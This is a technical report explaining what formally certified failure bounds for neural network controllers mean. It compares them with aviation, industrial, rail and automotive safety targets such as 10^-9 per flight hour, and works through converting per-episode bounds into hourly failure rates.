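# Certified failure probabilities for neural controllers and engineering safety targets

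## What does "safe with probability at least 0.99 over 100 steps" say?

A neural controller is a neural network that steers a physical system. It takes measurements of the system's state, such as position and speed, and returns a control action, such as a motor torque or a rudder angle. Engineers often train these networks by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves a controller through trial and reward. Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees*, observe that most reinforcement learning algorithms optimise expected performance and ignore safety constraints. A controller can perform well on average and still, on rare occasions, fail disastrously. Researchers in formal verification, the field that proves properties of programs and systems mathematically, try to close this gap. For some small systems,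 they can now prove statements such as "this neural controller keeps the system safe with probability at least 0.99 over 100 steps".

Safety engineers work with other quantities, such as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Both kinds of number describe how likely a bad event is, but whether it makes sense to compare them depends on what each one measures. The proved statement is short, and quoting only the "0.99" omits the definitions that contain most of its assumptions.

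### The closed loop and the plant model

The statement is about a closed loop, in which the controller and the system it steers affect each other at every step. Safety can't be judged from the network alone, because the same sharp left turn is harmless in an empty field but fatal beside a wall. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a single step as follows. Sensors measure the system's true state with a random error, giving an observed state. The network computes an action from the observed state, and the action moves the system from its true state to the next, where the cycle repeats. A small error in a reading slightly alters the action and therefore the next state, so errors can cancel or build up over a run.

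No proof can take hold of a physical machine directly. What the prover works with is a plant model ("plant" is the control engineer's word for the thing under control), meaning the equations and the noise distribution that stand for the physical system. Žikelić and colleagues use a common form:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, \omega_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(x_t).$$

Here $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ is the action, $\pi$ is the neural network and $f$ is the rule of motion. The disturbance $\omega_t$ is drawn afresh at random at every step from a distribution the modeller specifies. Together, $f$, $\pi$, this distribution and a starting state determine the probability of any set of possible runs.

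These plant models tend to be small. Žikelić and colleagues tested their method on a linear system, an inverted pendulum and an agent that must get past two obstacles, each with two state variables.

### The sentence, phrase by phrase

"Safe" means that the run stays out of the unsafe set, which contains the states that the certificate counts as failure. Someone has to define this set before the proof begins. For a lane-keeping car, it might contain every position outside the lane. Any run that enters the set fails, whether it touches the edge for one step or ends deep inside. The model in the formula above has states only at the steps, so the claim doesn't cover what happens between them unless the modeller has added a margin to the unsafe set to allow for it.

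"With probability" usually refers only to the modelled noise. *Safety Certification for Stochastic Systems via Neural Barrier Functions* (Mathiesen, Calvert and Laurenti, 2022) derives the probability measure over runs from the noise distribution. A value of 0.99 then means that the disturbance sequences that keep the run safe have a total probability of at least 0.99 under the model. It does not mean that 99 of 100 real vehicles will be safe, or that the verification has a 99% chance of being right. The remaining 1% covers faults such as a jammed actuator or a failed sensor only if the modeller has included them in the equations or the noise.

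The result depends heavily on the choice of noise. Zhi and colleagues studied a cart that balances a pole, with uniformly distributed errors in the observed state. They proved that the system stays safe with probability 1 when the errors are at most 0.01. With errors of up to 0.03, they found no such proof, and 207 episodes failed in their simulations. An episode is one run of the task that a certificate covers, from a permitted starting state to its end.

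In some set-ups, the probability accounts for more than noise. *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro and colleagues, 2026) allows a controller that chooses its actions at random, and draws the starting state from a distribution. Two certificates with the same probability can therefore average over different sources of randomness.

More commonly the starting state is not random at all, and the bound holds for every permitted one. The sentence does not mention this, but the definition behind it does. For a set $X_0$ of permitted starting states, a safe set $X_s$ and a horizon of $H$ steps, Mathiesen and colleagues define

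$$P_{\text{safe}} = \inf_{x_0 \in X_0} P\big(x_k \in X_s \text{ for all } k = 0, \dots, H \,\big|\, x_0\big).$$

The infimum selects the worst starting state in $X_0$, so the bound holds for any mixture of starting states in that set. This is a strength, because nobody needs to know how often each one will occur in operation. The bound does not apply to runs that begin outside $X_0$.

An average over starting states would be a weaker claim. If 98 of 100 starting states are always safe and the other two are safe only half the time, the average is still 0.99. Zhi and colleagues plot the mean of their certified bounds at 10,000 randomly chosen starting states. Each bound is proven for its own starting state, but the mean is not a guarantee for any particular one.

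### A bound is not an estimate

"At least" makes 0.99 a lower bound on the probability of safety. This is equivalent to a certified failure bound of 0.01, a proved upper limit on the probability that the modelled closed loop fails. The true probability of failure in the model could be 0.009 or one in a billion, and the proof would be equally valid. An analyst who instead estimates this probability simulates many episodes and counts the failures, which gives a frequency that should be near the true value but may be above or below it. The certified bound is never below the true value, but may be far above it.

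How far a certified bound lies from the true probability depends heavily on the method of proof. For a model of a moving vehicle, Mathiesen and colleagues report that an established technique based on polynomials either returned a safety bound of 0% or ran out of computing resources, while their own technique certified 87% for the same model. A bound of 0% is true of every system, so it shows only that the method failed to prove anything useful. Zhi and colleagues report that using simulation results in the search for a proof raised their lower bounds by 47.5% for the same controller. For the cart and pole with errors of up to 0.01, their basic method found no proof even though no simulated episode failed, but a more permissive version succeeded.

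Certified numbers are therefore a poor way to rank controllers. A controller with a bound of 0.87 may well be safer than one with a bound of 0.93. The number also often depends partly on which thresholds someone chose to test. Žikelić and colleagues, for example, ran their algorithm with several probability thresholds and reported the highest for which it succeeded.

An upper bound on the probability of safety would help, since neither bound can be off by more than the gap between them. Zhi and colleagues compute both bounds, and their simulated frequencies fall between them. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions*, from 2026, also addresses the problem of finding lower and upper bounds for all starting states. "Safe with probability at least 0.99 over 100 steps" gives only a lower bound, so readers can't tell from it how far the true failure probability is below 0.01.

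### The horizon, and claims without one

"Over 100 steps" gives the horizon, which is the number of steps or length of time over which a certificate holds. A step's duration depends on the control frequency, so the claim covers one second if the controller acts 100 times per second, and 100 minutes if it acts once per minute. The rule $f$ describes how the system moves during one step of a particular length, so a proof for a network that acts ten times per second does not carry over to the same network acting fifty times per second. Some work, such as *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026), instead models the system in continuous time, using stochastic differential equations.

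The certified probability also depends on the horizon $H$. In the result that Mathiesen and colleagues use, the certified failure bound has the form $\gamma + \beta H$, where $\gamma$ depends on the starting states and $\beta$ is an allowance for each step. The guarantee therefore weakens as the horizon grows, unless $\beta$ is zero.

Safety guarantees often cover a fixed number of steps because, for many systems, the probability of staying safe forever is zero. A system with a one in a thousand chance of failing at each step, independently of the past, survives 100 steps with probability 0.905, 1,000 steps with probability 0.368 and 10,000 steps with probability of about 0.00005. Mathiesen and colleagues point out that when the noise is unbounded, as with a normal distribution, the system will eventually enter any unsafe region with probability 1. Zhi and colleagues turned to fixed horizons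 because their lower bounds on the probability of safety over unlimited time approached zero.

A fixed horizon has a drawback of its own, which is that a car that never leaves its parking space can satisfy the claim. Many researchers therefore certify a reach-avoid probability, the probability of reaching a target set without first entering the unsafe set. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, write it, for a target set $X_T$ and an unsafe set $X_U$, as

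$$P\big(\text{there is a step } t \text{ with } x_t \in X_T \text{ and } x_{t'} \notin X_U \text{ for all } t' \le t\big).$$

This expression has no time limit, so reaching the target at step four million counts the same as reaching it at step 40. A run that never reaches the target counts as a failure even if it never hits anything, so a shortfall of 0.01 has to cover both collisions and unfinished tasks. The claim also applies only until the system reaches the target. The system may later leave the target and enter the unsafe set without contradicting the claim.

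A guarantee of safety over 100 steps covers a definite duration once the control frequency is known, but it does not cover whether the task gets done. A reach-avoid guarantee without a time limit covers completion with some probability, but has no duration in seconds at any control frequency. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) specifies a target set, an unsafe set and a horizon together, so the label "reach-avoid" alone does not show whether there is a deadline.

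### Three routes to such a number

Abate and colleagues note that reinforcement learning methods typically give no guarantee that the trained controller meets its specification with any given probability, except possibly when there are finitely many states and actions. Researchers obtain such a guarantee in three main ways.

- A certificate function assigns a number to every state and meets fixed conditions that together limit the chance of reaching the unsafe set, so that, as *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) explains, nobody has to run the system forward in time.
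- A finite abstraction replaces the continuous plant model with a finite one that an algorithm can solve, which is how *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) arrives at upper bounds on the probability of failure within a given number of steps.
- Sampling infers a bound from a limited number of observed or simulated transitions or runs, and the bound then holds only with a stated confidence, because the sample may be unrepresentative.

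The routes can overlap. For example, *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes how to build a finite abstraction from sampled trajectories.

### A running example

From here on, this report uses an invented example of a neural controller that acts 10 times per second. Its designers have proved that, from every permitted starting state, the modelled closed loop stays out of the unsafe set with probability at least 0.99 over 100 steps. An episode of 100 steps lasts 10 seconds, and the certified upper bound on its probability of failure is 0.01.

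Whether this guarantee is good enough depends partly on how often the task occurs and how serious a failure is, and the guarantee specifies neither. A manoeuvre that a vehicle performs once in its life exposes people to far less risk than one it repeats all day, and the unsafe set may represent a crash or a wheel on a painted line. The proof also assumes that the plant model is correct. Badings and colleagues list robustness to changes in the system's dynamics as future work, so their certificates also depend on whether the model is right.

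## Where does one failure per billion flight hours come from, and what does it count?

One failure per billion flight hours, usually written $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, is a quantitative safety objective, which is the highest average probability that an aviation regulator allows for a failure condition of a given severity. A failure condition is an aircraft-level state with adverse effects caused by one or more failures, such as the loss of all control over pitch. The objective therefore limits how often a whole aircraft enters one particular failure condition, while the certificate in the running example limits how often a modelled closed loop enters an unsafe set.

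### Three rough inputs and a division

British regulators worked out the figure, first for Concorde and then for airliners in general. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tells the history in its current guidance for large aeroplanes, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). In the 1960s, the British authority put the probability of a severe accident at about one per million flight hours, and estimated that the aircraft's own systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents. It concluded that systems should cause fewer than one severe accident per ten million flight hours:

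$$10^{-6} \times 0.1 = 10^{-7} \text{ per flight hour}.$$

This limit covered all catastrophic failure conditions together, so checking it meant analysing every system on the aircraft and adding up the results. The British authority found this impractical while certifying Concorde. It therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions due to its systems, and gave each an equal share:

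$$\frac{10^{-7}}{100} = 10^{-9} \text{ per flight hour}.$$

The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), then the European regulators' joint body, went through the same steps in *System Design and Analysis*, guidance that newer texts have since replaced. The JAA wrote that it had assumed the number 100 "arbitrarily". The FAA adopted the British approach in 1982.

Accounts of the starting point differ. The JAA began with one serious accident per million hours from operational and airframe-related causes, and argued that new designs should do no worse than the share of that rate caused by systems. *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, an article in the trade magazine Vertical, begins with about four accidents per million hours from all causes in the 1970s. It attributes four per ten million hours to systems, which makes the target of one per ten million a fourfold improvement. The JAA's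 account is more reliable because it describes the regulators' own reasoning, but the disagreement suggests that the inputs were accurate only to within an order of magnitude. The result is equally sensitive to the number of failure conditions, since assuming 1,000 would have given $10^{-10}$.

The FAA no longer uses this derivation to justify the number. It has kept the value because experience in service has been acceptable, which it attributes to fail-safe design and engineering judgement as well as to the calculations. It also states that its probability values are not accident-rate goals.

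### Severity classes and their objectives

Section 25.1309 of the American and European rules for large aeroplanes requires that the more severe a failure's effects are, the less probable the failure must be. The FAA's 2024 guidance gives the following severity classes and probability objectives.

| Severity | Typical effects | Permitted probability, in words | Average probability per flight hour |
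|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No requirement | No requirement |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | Probable | About $10^{-3}$ or less |
| Major | Significantly smaller safety margins, physical distress, possibly injuries | Remote | About $10^{-5}$ or less |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people other than the flight crew | Extremely remote | About $10^{-7}$ or less |
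| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | Extremely improbable | About $10^{-9}$ or less |

For hazardous and catastrophic conditions, the FAA may still accept a calculated probability up to three times the target as "on the order of" it, so an applicant can pass with $3 \times 10^{-9}$ against a target of $10^{-9}$. For major conditions, the factor is two. The FAA allows this margin because data on component failures are rarely precise enough to support a tighter one. Applicants do not have to calculate a probability for minor conditions.

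The FAA added the hazardous class in August 2024 through an amendment to section 25.1309, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). The FAA says that its classes and probability terms now match those of the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), but the wording still differs slightly. The European definition, as reproduced by the aviation training company Sassofia (2024), refers to injured occupants of the aeroplane. The American definition refers to persons, and the FAA expects applicants to consider ground crew as well.

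The phrases in the third column also have definitions that don't depend on the numbers. An extremely improbable condition is one that nobody expects to occur during the total operational life of all aeroplanes of the type. An extremely remote one may occur a few times in that period. A calculated probability below $10^{-9}$ does not satisfy the FAA if relevant experience indicates that the condition can occur.

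### One failure condition, which is neither a component nor an aircraft

Individual components may fail far more often than $10^{-9}$ per hour. Suppose an aeroplane has two independent channels for moving the elevator, and losing both is catastrophic. Each channel fails at a rate of $10^{-5}$ per hour, which is 10,000 times the objective. The crew confirms before every flight that both channels are working, and the average flight lasts 5 hours. The probability that a given channel fails during a flight is about $5 \times 10^{-5}$, so the probability that both fail is about $2.5 \times 10^{-9}$. Dividing by 5 hours gives $5 \times 10^{-10}$ per flight hour, which meets the objective.

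The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If one channel failure in a thousand comes from a cause that disables both channels, such as the failure of a shared power supply, the aeroplane loses both at a rate of $10^{-8}$ per hour, which is ten times the objective. The FAA treats any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent, and no single failure may lead to a catastrophic condition, regardless of its probability. Applicants therefore can't use the $10^{-9}$ figure to justify a part that could bring down the aircraft by itself.

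Hidden failures can have a similar effect on the result. Suppose that the second channel is a standby whose failure is found only at inspections, which take place every 1,000 hours. At a random moment, the probability that it has already failed is about 0.005. The aeroplane then loses both channels at a rate of $10^{-5} \times 0.005 = 5 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour, fifty times the objective. To limit this, the FAA suggests keeping the product of a hidden failure's rate and the time it can persist to at most 1/1,000. In a simple two-failure case, the remaining failure must then have a probability of about $10^{-6}$ per flight hour to meet the $10^{-9}$ objective.

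The objective applies to each failure condition, not to the aircraft as a whole. If an aircraft has 100 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, their probabilities add up to at most $10^{-7}$ per flight hour, and with 300 the sum can reach $3 \times 10^{-7}$ even though every condition still meets its objective. By giving each condition a fixed share, the British authority removed the need to add up the probabilities, but it also removed the check on the total.

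The calculation leaves out several ways to lose an aircraft. The FAA exempts certain jams of the flight controls and uncontained engine rotor failures from the probability requirement because other rules cover them. It also considers it infeasible to quantify flight crew errors. EASA takes much the same view in its guidance on flight-deck equipment, included in *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, and makes any applicant who wants to quantify crew errors responsible for showing that the method is valid. Software errors have no failure rate in the calculation either, because regulators control them through the development process.

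### An average over flights and over the fleet

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as a quotient:

$$\bar{p} = \frac{\text{predicted occurrences over the operating life of all aeroplanes of the type}}{\text{total operating hours of all those aeroplanes}}.$$

Nobody can observe this quantity when the aeroplane is new, so engineers predict it. They define an average flight, with a typical duration and a typical split between climb, cruise, descent and other phases. From component failure rates, they calculate the probability that the failure condition occurs during that flight. If hidden failures make some flights riskier than others, the engineers average the probability over all the flights between inspections. Finally, they divide the probability per flight by the average flight's duration in hours, as in the elevator example.

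The chance that a failure condition with a rate of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour ever occurs in a fleet depends on the fleet's total flight hours. A hundred aeroplanes that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years accumulate about ten million hours. One failure condition at the limit then has a 1% chance of occurring during the fleet's life, and 100 such conditions would together produce about one occurrence. If 5,000 aeroplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they accumulate 375 million hours. The chance that a single condition at the limit occurs at least once is then about 31%, which is hard to reconcile with the verbal definition of extremely improbable. For a large fleet, the verbal definition is therefore stricter than the numerical limit.

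An average per flight hour can also conceal whether the risk depends on the length of the flight. MathPages, a personal website on mathematics and physics, compares two systems, one whose hazard grows in proportion to flight length and one whose hazard is the same on every flight. On an aeroplane with 10-hour flights, both just meet the objective of $10^{-9}$ per flight hour, which means a probability of $10^{-8}$ per flight. On an aeroplane with 2-hour flights, the first system still averages $10^{-9}$ per flight hour. The second still has a probability of $10^{-8}$ per flight, but over only 2 hours, so its average rises to $5 \times 10^{-9}$ per flight hour.

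For this reason, the FAA does not let applicants average a hazard confined to one phase of flight over the whole flight. If a failure matters only during landing, the applicant must apply the objective to each flight and divide the probability per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts. A landing hazard of $10^{-8}$ per flight is therefore ten times the catastrophic objective on both aeroplanes.

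An applicant should also usually assume a probability of 1 for meeting a condition that the aeroplane is meant to handle, such as landing in very low visibility. The calculated risk is therefore no lower even if low visibility is rare. For various other conditions, the FAA publishes probabilities that applicants may use without further justification.

Even with these exceptions, the aviation objective is an average over typical flights, whereas the certificate in the running example holds for the worst permitted starting state. If a controller has a 1% chance of failing from one rare starting state and almost no chance of failing from any other, its certified failure bound can't be lower than 1%, but its average failure probability could be thousands of times smaller.

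### Smaller aeroplanes have weaker objectives

The figure of $10^{-9}$ doesn't apply to every aeroplane. For small aeroplanes, the FAA repeated the British reasoning with different inputs in a circular from 2011, AC 23.1309-1E. It estimated that single-engine aeroplanes of up to 6,000 pounds (2.7 tonnes) had about one fatal accident per 10,000 hours of flight in restricted visibility, again with about 10% due to systems. It assumed, again arbitrarily, that these simpler aeroplanes have about ten potentially catastrophic failure conditions. The objective for each is then

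$$\frac{10^{-4} \times 0.1}{10} = 10^{-6} \text{ per flight hour}.$$

The circular divides aeroplanes into four classes. The limit for a catastrophic condition is $10^{-6}$ for typical light aeroplanes with one piston engine, and $10^{-7}$ for aeroplanes of similar weight with several engines or a turbine. It is $10^{-8}$ for most aeroplanes above 6,000 pounds, and $10^{-9}$ for commuter aeroplanes. The limits for hazardous conditions range from $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-7}$.

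A failure that kills everyone on board can therefore be a thousand times more likely in a light aeroplane than in an airliner and still meet the light aeroplane's safety objective. One reason is that regulators start from the safety record of each kind of aeroplane and aim for an improvement that owners can afford. If the objective were too strict, owners might go without equipment that would make them safer overall. The failure probability allowed for a neural controller therefore depends on the kind of aircraft it is designed for.

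### Targets per event

A failure rate per hour suits a function that works all the time. For a function that has to work only occasionally, such as a valve that must open when the pressure in a tank gets too high, engineers instead use the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that the function fails when it is called on once.

IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical and electronic safety systems, has targets of both kinds. It divides safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest. Low demand means the function has to act no more than once a year. The table shows the bands from the 2010 edition.

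| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous operation: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-1}$ | $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-5}$ |
| SIL 2 | $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-2}$ | $10^{-7}$ to $10^{-6}$ |
| SIL 3 | $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-8}$ to $10^{-7}$ |
| SIL 4 | $10^{-5}$ to $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-9}$ to $10^{-8}$ |

The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is close to the number of hours in a year. They are not interchangeable, though. Take a device that develops dangerous faults at a rate of $2 \times 10^{-6}$ per hour, where only an annual test reveals them. On average, the fault has been present for half of the test interval, so the probability of failure on demand is about

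$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times (2 \times 10^{-6}) \times 8{,}760 \approx 0.009.$$

This lies in the SIL 2 band for low demand. In continuous operation, the same device falls in the SIL 1 band. (A device also has to meet requirements on its architecture and development before anyone can claim a level for it.)

The certified failure bound of 0.01 per episode is not equivalent to a probability of failure on demand of 0.01, which would be on the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. A probability of failure on demand includes the chance that the hardware is already broken when the demand arrives. The certificate covers that chance only if the plant model includes it. A controller that runs many episodes a day is also not a low-demand function, so the left-hand column doesn't apply to it.

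Aviation has its own targets per event, mostly for landing. An instrument landing system guides aircraft to the runway with two radio signals, the localiser for sideways position and the glide path for height. A transmitter could send wrong guidance without anyone noticing. For landings in the lowest visibility, the international standards in Annex 10 to the Chicago Convention limit the probability of this to $0.5 \times 10^{-9}$ in any landing for each signal, or $10^{-9}$ for both together. For satellite guidance in less demanding conditions, the limit on undetected errors is $2 \times 10^{-7}$ in any approach. The same standards limit the chance of losing satellite guidance unexpectedly to $8 \times 10^{-6}$ in any 15 seconds. This limit is looser because the crew notices the loss and can usually break off the approach.

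Those targets concern faults in equipment. The rules for automatic landing also limit how often a system with no faults may land badly because of wind, sensor errors and other normal variation. Under EASA's specifications for all-weather operations, CS-AWO, the probability that the aeroplane touches down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway must be no more than $10^{-6}$ per landing. The same limit applies to touching down with the outer landing gear more than 21 metres from the centreline. Applicants show that they meet these limits mainly by simulating large numbers of landings and checking the simulations against flight tests.

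The touchdown limits are the targets in this section most similar to a certificate for a neural controller. Both concern a closed loop under random disturbance and limit the probability of a specific event in a single run of a task. The specifications also set a looser limit of $10^{-5}$ for when one variable, such as the wind, stays at its worst permitted value while the others vary as usual. This case is partway between an average over all conditions and the certificate's worst case over all starting states. In the running example, the bound of 0.01 per episode is 10,000 times the average touchdown limit and 1,000 times the looser one.

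Railways and road vehicles mostly use rates per hour. EU Regulation 402/2013, as amended in 2015, sets design targets for failures of railway technical systems. ISO 26262 sets targets for electronic systems in road vehicles by automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), of which ASIL D is the strictest.

| Field | Event counted | Limit | Per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large aeroplanes | One catastrophic failure condition | About $10^{-9}$ | Flight hour |
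| Light aeroplanes with one piston engine | One catastrophic failure condition | $10^{-6}$ | Flight hour |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4, continuous operation | Dangerous failure of one safety function | $10^{-8}$ | Hour |
| IEC 61508, SIL 4, low demand | Failure of one safety function when called on | $10^{-4}$ | Demand |
| Instrument landing, lowest visibility | Undetected false guidance from one signal | $0.5 \times 10^{-9}$ | Landing |
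| Automatic landing | Touchdown less than 60 metres past the start of the runway | $10^{-6}$ on average | Landing |
| Rail | Failure of a function that could directly cause an accident with multiple deaths | $10^{-9}$ | Operating hour |
| Road vehicles, ASIL D | Random hardware failures that violate one safety goal | $10^{-8}$ | Operating hour |

The road figure of $10^{-8}$ counts only random hardware failures, such as a memory cell that flips or a solder joint that cracks. If a lane-keeping function steers into a barrier because its designers misjudged how it would respond to a wet road, the event does not count, because the hardware worked correctly. A certificate for a neural controller instead covers the behaviour of the intact system and usually leaves out hardware failures.

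## How is a probability per episode turned into a failure rate per hour?

Converting a probability per episode into a rate per hour requires the number of episodes per hour. That number depends on how the operator uses the controller, so the same bound of 0.01 per episode can allow several failures an hour or one a century.

*The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000) gives the example of the software that protects the Sizewell B nuclear reactor, whose target was at most one failure in 1,000 demands. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems* (Burns and Littlewood) explains why engineers prefer a rate for continuous control. A control program completes a cycle every few tens of milliseconds, but its failures may be thousands of hours apart. On that time scale, a failed cycle is effectively a point in continuous time, so counting failures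 per hour is more natural than counting them per cycle. In the running example, an hour contains 36,000 steps, or 360 episodes.

### Episodes that follow one another without a break

Suppose that the controller runs continuously, so that each episode of length $T$ starts as soon as the previous one ends. If every episode has a certified failure bound of $p$ and starts in a state that the certificate covers, the probability of getting through $n$ episodes is at least $(1-p)^n$. A system that fails at a constant rate $\lambda$ survives for a time $t$ with probability $e^{-\lambda t}$. Equating the two for a single episode gives an upper limit on the failure rate:

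$$\lambda \le \frac{-\ln(1-p)}{T}.$$

When $p$ is small, $-\ln(1-p)$ is almost equal to $p$, so $p/T$ is accurate enough. At $p = 0.01$ the difference is 0.5%. The real rate may vary during an episode. If all the risk falls in the first second, the formula still gives an upper bound on the average rate over whole episodes, but not on the rate during that second.

In the running example, $p = 0.01$ and $T$ is 10 seconds, or 1/360 of an hour, so the limit is $0.01005 \times 360 \approx 3.6$ failures per hour. The probability of an hour without failure is at least $0.99^{360} \approx 0.027$, so the chance of at least one failure in an hour could be as high as 0.97. After 69 episodes, or 11.5 minutes, the guaranteed probability of survival is below one half.

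The proof doesn't rule out failures at these levels, but it gives no reason to expect them. The figure of 3.6 assumes that someone restores the system after each failure. If the first failure destroys the vehicle, the relevant figure is 0.97.

The result also depends on the control frequency. The same bound would allow 36 failures per hour at 100 steps per second, but only about 0.006 per hour at one step per minute.

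Engineers can also work backwards from a target. To stay within $10^{-9}$ failures per hour in continuous operation, each 10-second episode needs a bound of

$$p \le 1 - e^{-10^{-9}/360} \approx 2.8 \times 10^{-12}.$$

This is about 3.6 billion times smaller than 0.01.

### A task done a few times per flight

Many tasks occupy only part of a flight. If the controller performs its task $k$ times per flight, and the average flight lasts $D$ hours, the limit is

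$$\text{failures per flight hour} \le \frac{kp}{D}.$$

This formula follows from adding expected values. Each run contributes at most $p$ expected failures, so a flight contributes at most $kp$, whether or not the runs influence one another. If $k$ varies between flights, the mean of $k$ can be used instead, provided that the decision to start a run doesn't change the disturbances the controller meets. This condition fails if, for example, the crew switches the controller on only in gusty weather but the plant model assumes ordinary weather.

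With one run per two-hour flight, the bound of 0.01 gives a limit of 0.005 failures per flight hour. With five minutes of continuous use per flight, $k$ is 30 and the limit rises to 0.15. The formula for continuous operation gives practically the same answer, since 3.6 failures per hour over a twelfth of an hour is 0.3 per flight, or 0.15 per flight hour.

If the task belongs to a single phase such as landing, the FAA's one-hour rule applies, and the bound of 0.01 counts as 0.01 per flight hour, not 0.005. MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* disputes this rule. It argues that dividing by flight duration is meant to make aeroplanes with different flight lengths comparable, and that the probability of failure on a flight depends on the total hazard, not on when in the flight it occurs. According to the article, EASA's method divides by the average duration even for hazards in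 a single phase, so the two regulators would get different results for the same aeroplane.

The arithmetic in this objection is sound, but the FAA wants a hazard to meet the limit under the conditions in which it arises. The FAA's rule is also not always stricter. On half-hour flights, a bound of 0.01 becomes 0.02 per hour when divided by the duration, but 0.01 when divided by one hour. For a neural controller with that bound, the choice hardly matters, because either result is millions of times above $10^{-9}$.

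The table compares these cases. Its last column shows the bound per episode that would meet a target of $10^{-9}$ per hour. That target applies only if entering the unsafe set counts as a catastrophic failure condition on a large aeroplane.

| Use of the controller | Limit that follows from a bound of 0.01 | Bound per episode needed for $10^{-9}$ per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous operation | 3.6 failures per hour | $2.8 \times 10^{-12}$ |
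| Five minutes in every two-hour flight | 0.15 per flight hour | $6.7 \times 10^{-11}$ |
| One episode per two-hour flight | 0.005 per flight hour | $2 \times 10^{-9}$ |
| One episode per flight, in landing only, under the FAA's rule | 0.01 per flight hour | $10^{-9}$ |

### When one certificate can cover many episodes

The formula for continuous operation uses the product $(1-p)^n$, the same rule as for independent events, although successive episodes are dependent because each begins in the state where the last one ended. The product is still valid if every episode that stays safe ends inside the set of permitted starting states $X_0$ and the bound holds for every state in that set.

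The proof goes one episode at a time. Let $G_n$ be the event that the first $n$ episodes all stay safe, and let $y$ be the state in which episode $n+1$ begins. If $G_n$ has occurred, the first condition places $y$ in $X_0$. In the plant model, the future depends only on the present state and on fresh disturbances, so it makes no difference how the system arrived at $y$. By the second condition, the next episode then stays safe with probability at least $1-p$. Averaging over the possible values of $y$ gives

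$$P(G_{n+1}) = E\big[\mathbf{1}_{G_n} \cdot P_y(\text{safe for } H \text{ steps})\big] \ge (1-p)\,P(G_n),$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{G_n}$ equals 1 if $G_n$ occurs and 0 otherwise. Since $P(G_1) \ge 1-p$, repeating the step yields $P(G_n) \ge (1-p)^n$.

Multiplying per-episode safety probabilities can give the wrong answer when episodes end outside $X_0$. For example, a vehicle starts anywhere within 0.4 metres of the lane's centre ($X_0$) and drifts to the right by exactly 1 centimetre per step. The unsafe set begins 1.5 metres from the centre. After a 100-step episode the vehicle is at most 1.4 metres from the centre, so every episode that starts in $X_0$ is safe and the certified failure bound is zero. Multiplying would imply that two episodes in a row are also certain to be safe, but every run enters the unsafe set by step 190. The certificate is still correct, because it only covers episodes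 that start in $X_0$, and the second episode doesn't.

The second condition excludes bounds that are averages over starting states. In the earlier example, an average of 0.99 hides two bad starting states, each safe only half the time. If the closed loop tends to finish episodes in one of these states, the next episode fails half the time. An average bound is valid for the first episode only if the starting state has the assumed distribution, and for later episodes only if the closed loop reproduces that distribution. The theorem of Žikelić and colleagues holds separately for every starting state in the permitted set, as chaining requires.

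The proof also requires the state to contain everything that affects the future. If the neural network has internal memory, or a gust lasts for many steps, the state variables must include that memory or the wind speed. The permitted starting set must then cover every value that these variables can have at the end of a safe episode.

The guarantee "safe with probability at least 0.99 over 100 steps" doesn't establish where an episode ends. The limit of 3.6 failures per hour therefore applies to the running example only if its designers also prove where each episode ends, which they can do in several ways.

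They can certify the stronger event that a run stays safe and ends in $X_0$, so any run that ends elsewhere counts as a failure. If 1% of runs may enter the unsafe set and a further 5% may end safely outside $X_0$, the bound per episode becomes 0.06 and the limit on the failure rate becomes about 22 per hour. This limit includes both real failures and safe runs after which the guarantee no longer applies.

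They can also enlarge $X_0$ until every safe run ends inside it. The certified bound is for the worst starting state, so adding states cannot improve it and may weaken it. No enlargement works in the drifting example because the vehicle never turns back.

A third possibility is to have a pilot or another controller bring the system back to $X_0$ between episodes. Both the recovery and the handover then need their own safety arguments. If the system starts an episode outside $X_0$ with probability $s$, the probability of failure per episode is at most $s + p$. For example, if the approach leaves an aircraft outside $X_0$ once in 1,000 flights, the bound is about 0.001 per landing even if the landing certificate gives $p = 0$.

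### Claims without a time limit, and very long horizons

A reach-avoid claim without a time limit has no $T$ to put into the formula, so converting it to an hourly rate requires knowing how often the task is performed. If a delivery robot reaches its next station without a collision with probability at least 0.99, the failure probability is at most 0.01 per trip. Ten trips an hour give at most 0.1 failures per hour, and one trip a day gives at most about 0.0004. The rate for a protection system likewise depends on how often it is needed. If a reactor needs its protection software once a year, one failure in 1,000 demands amounts to about $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ failures per hour, and with ten demands a year the rate is ten times higher.

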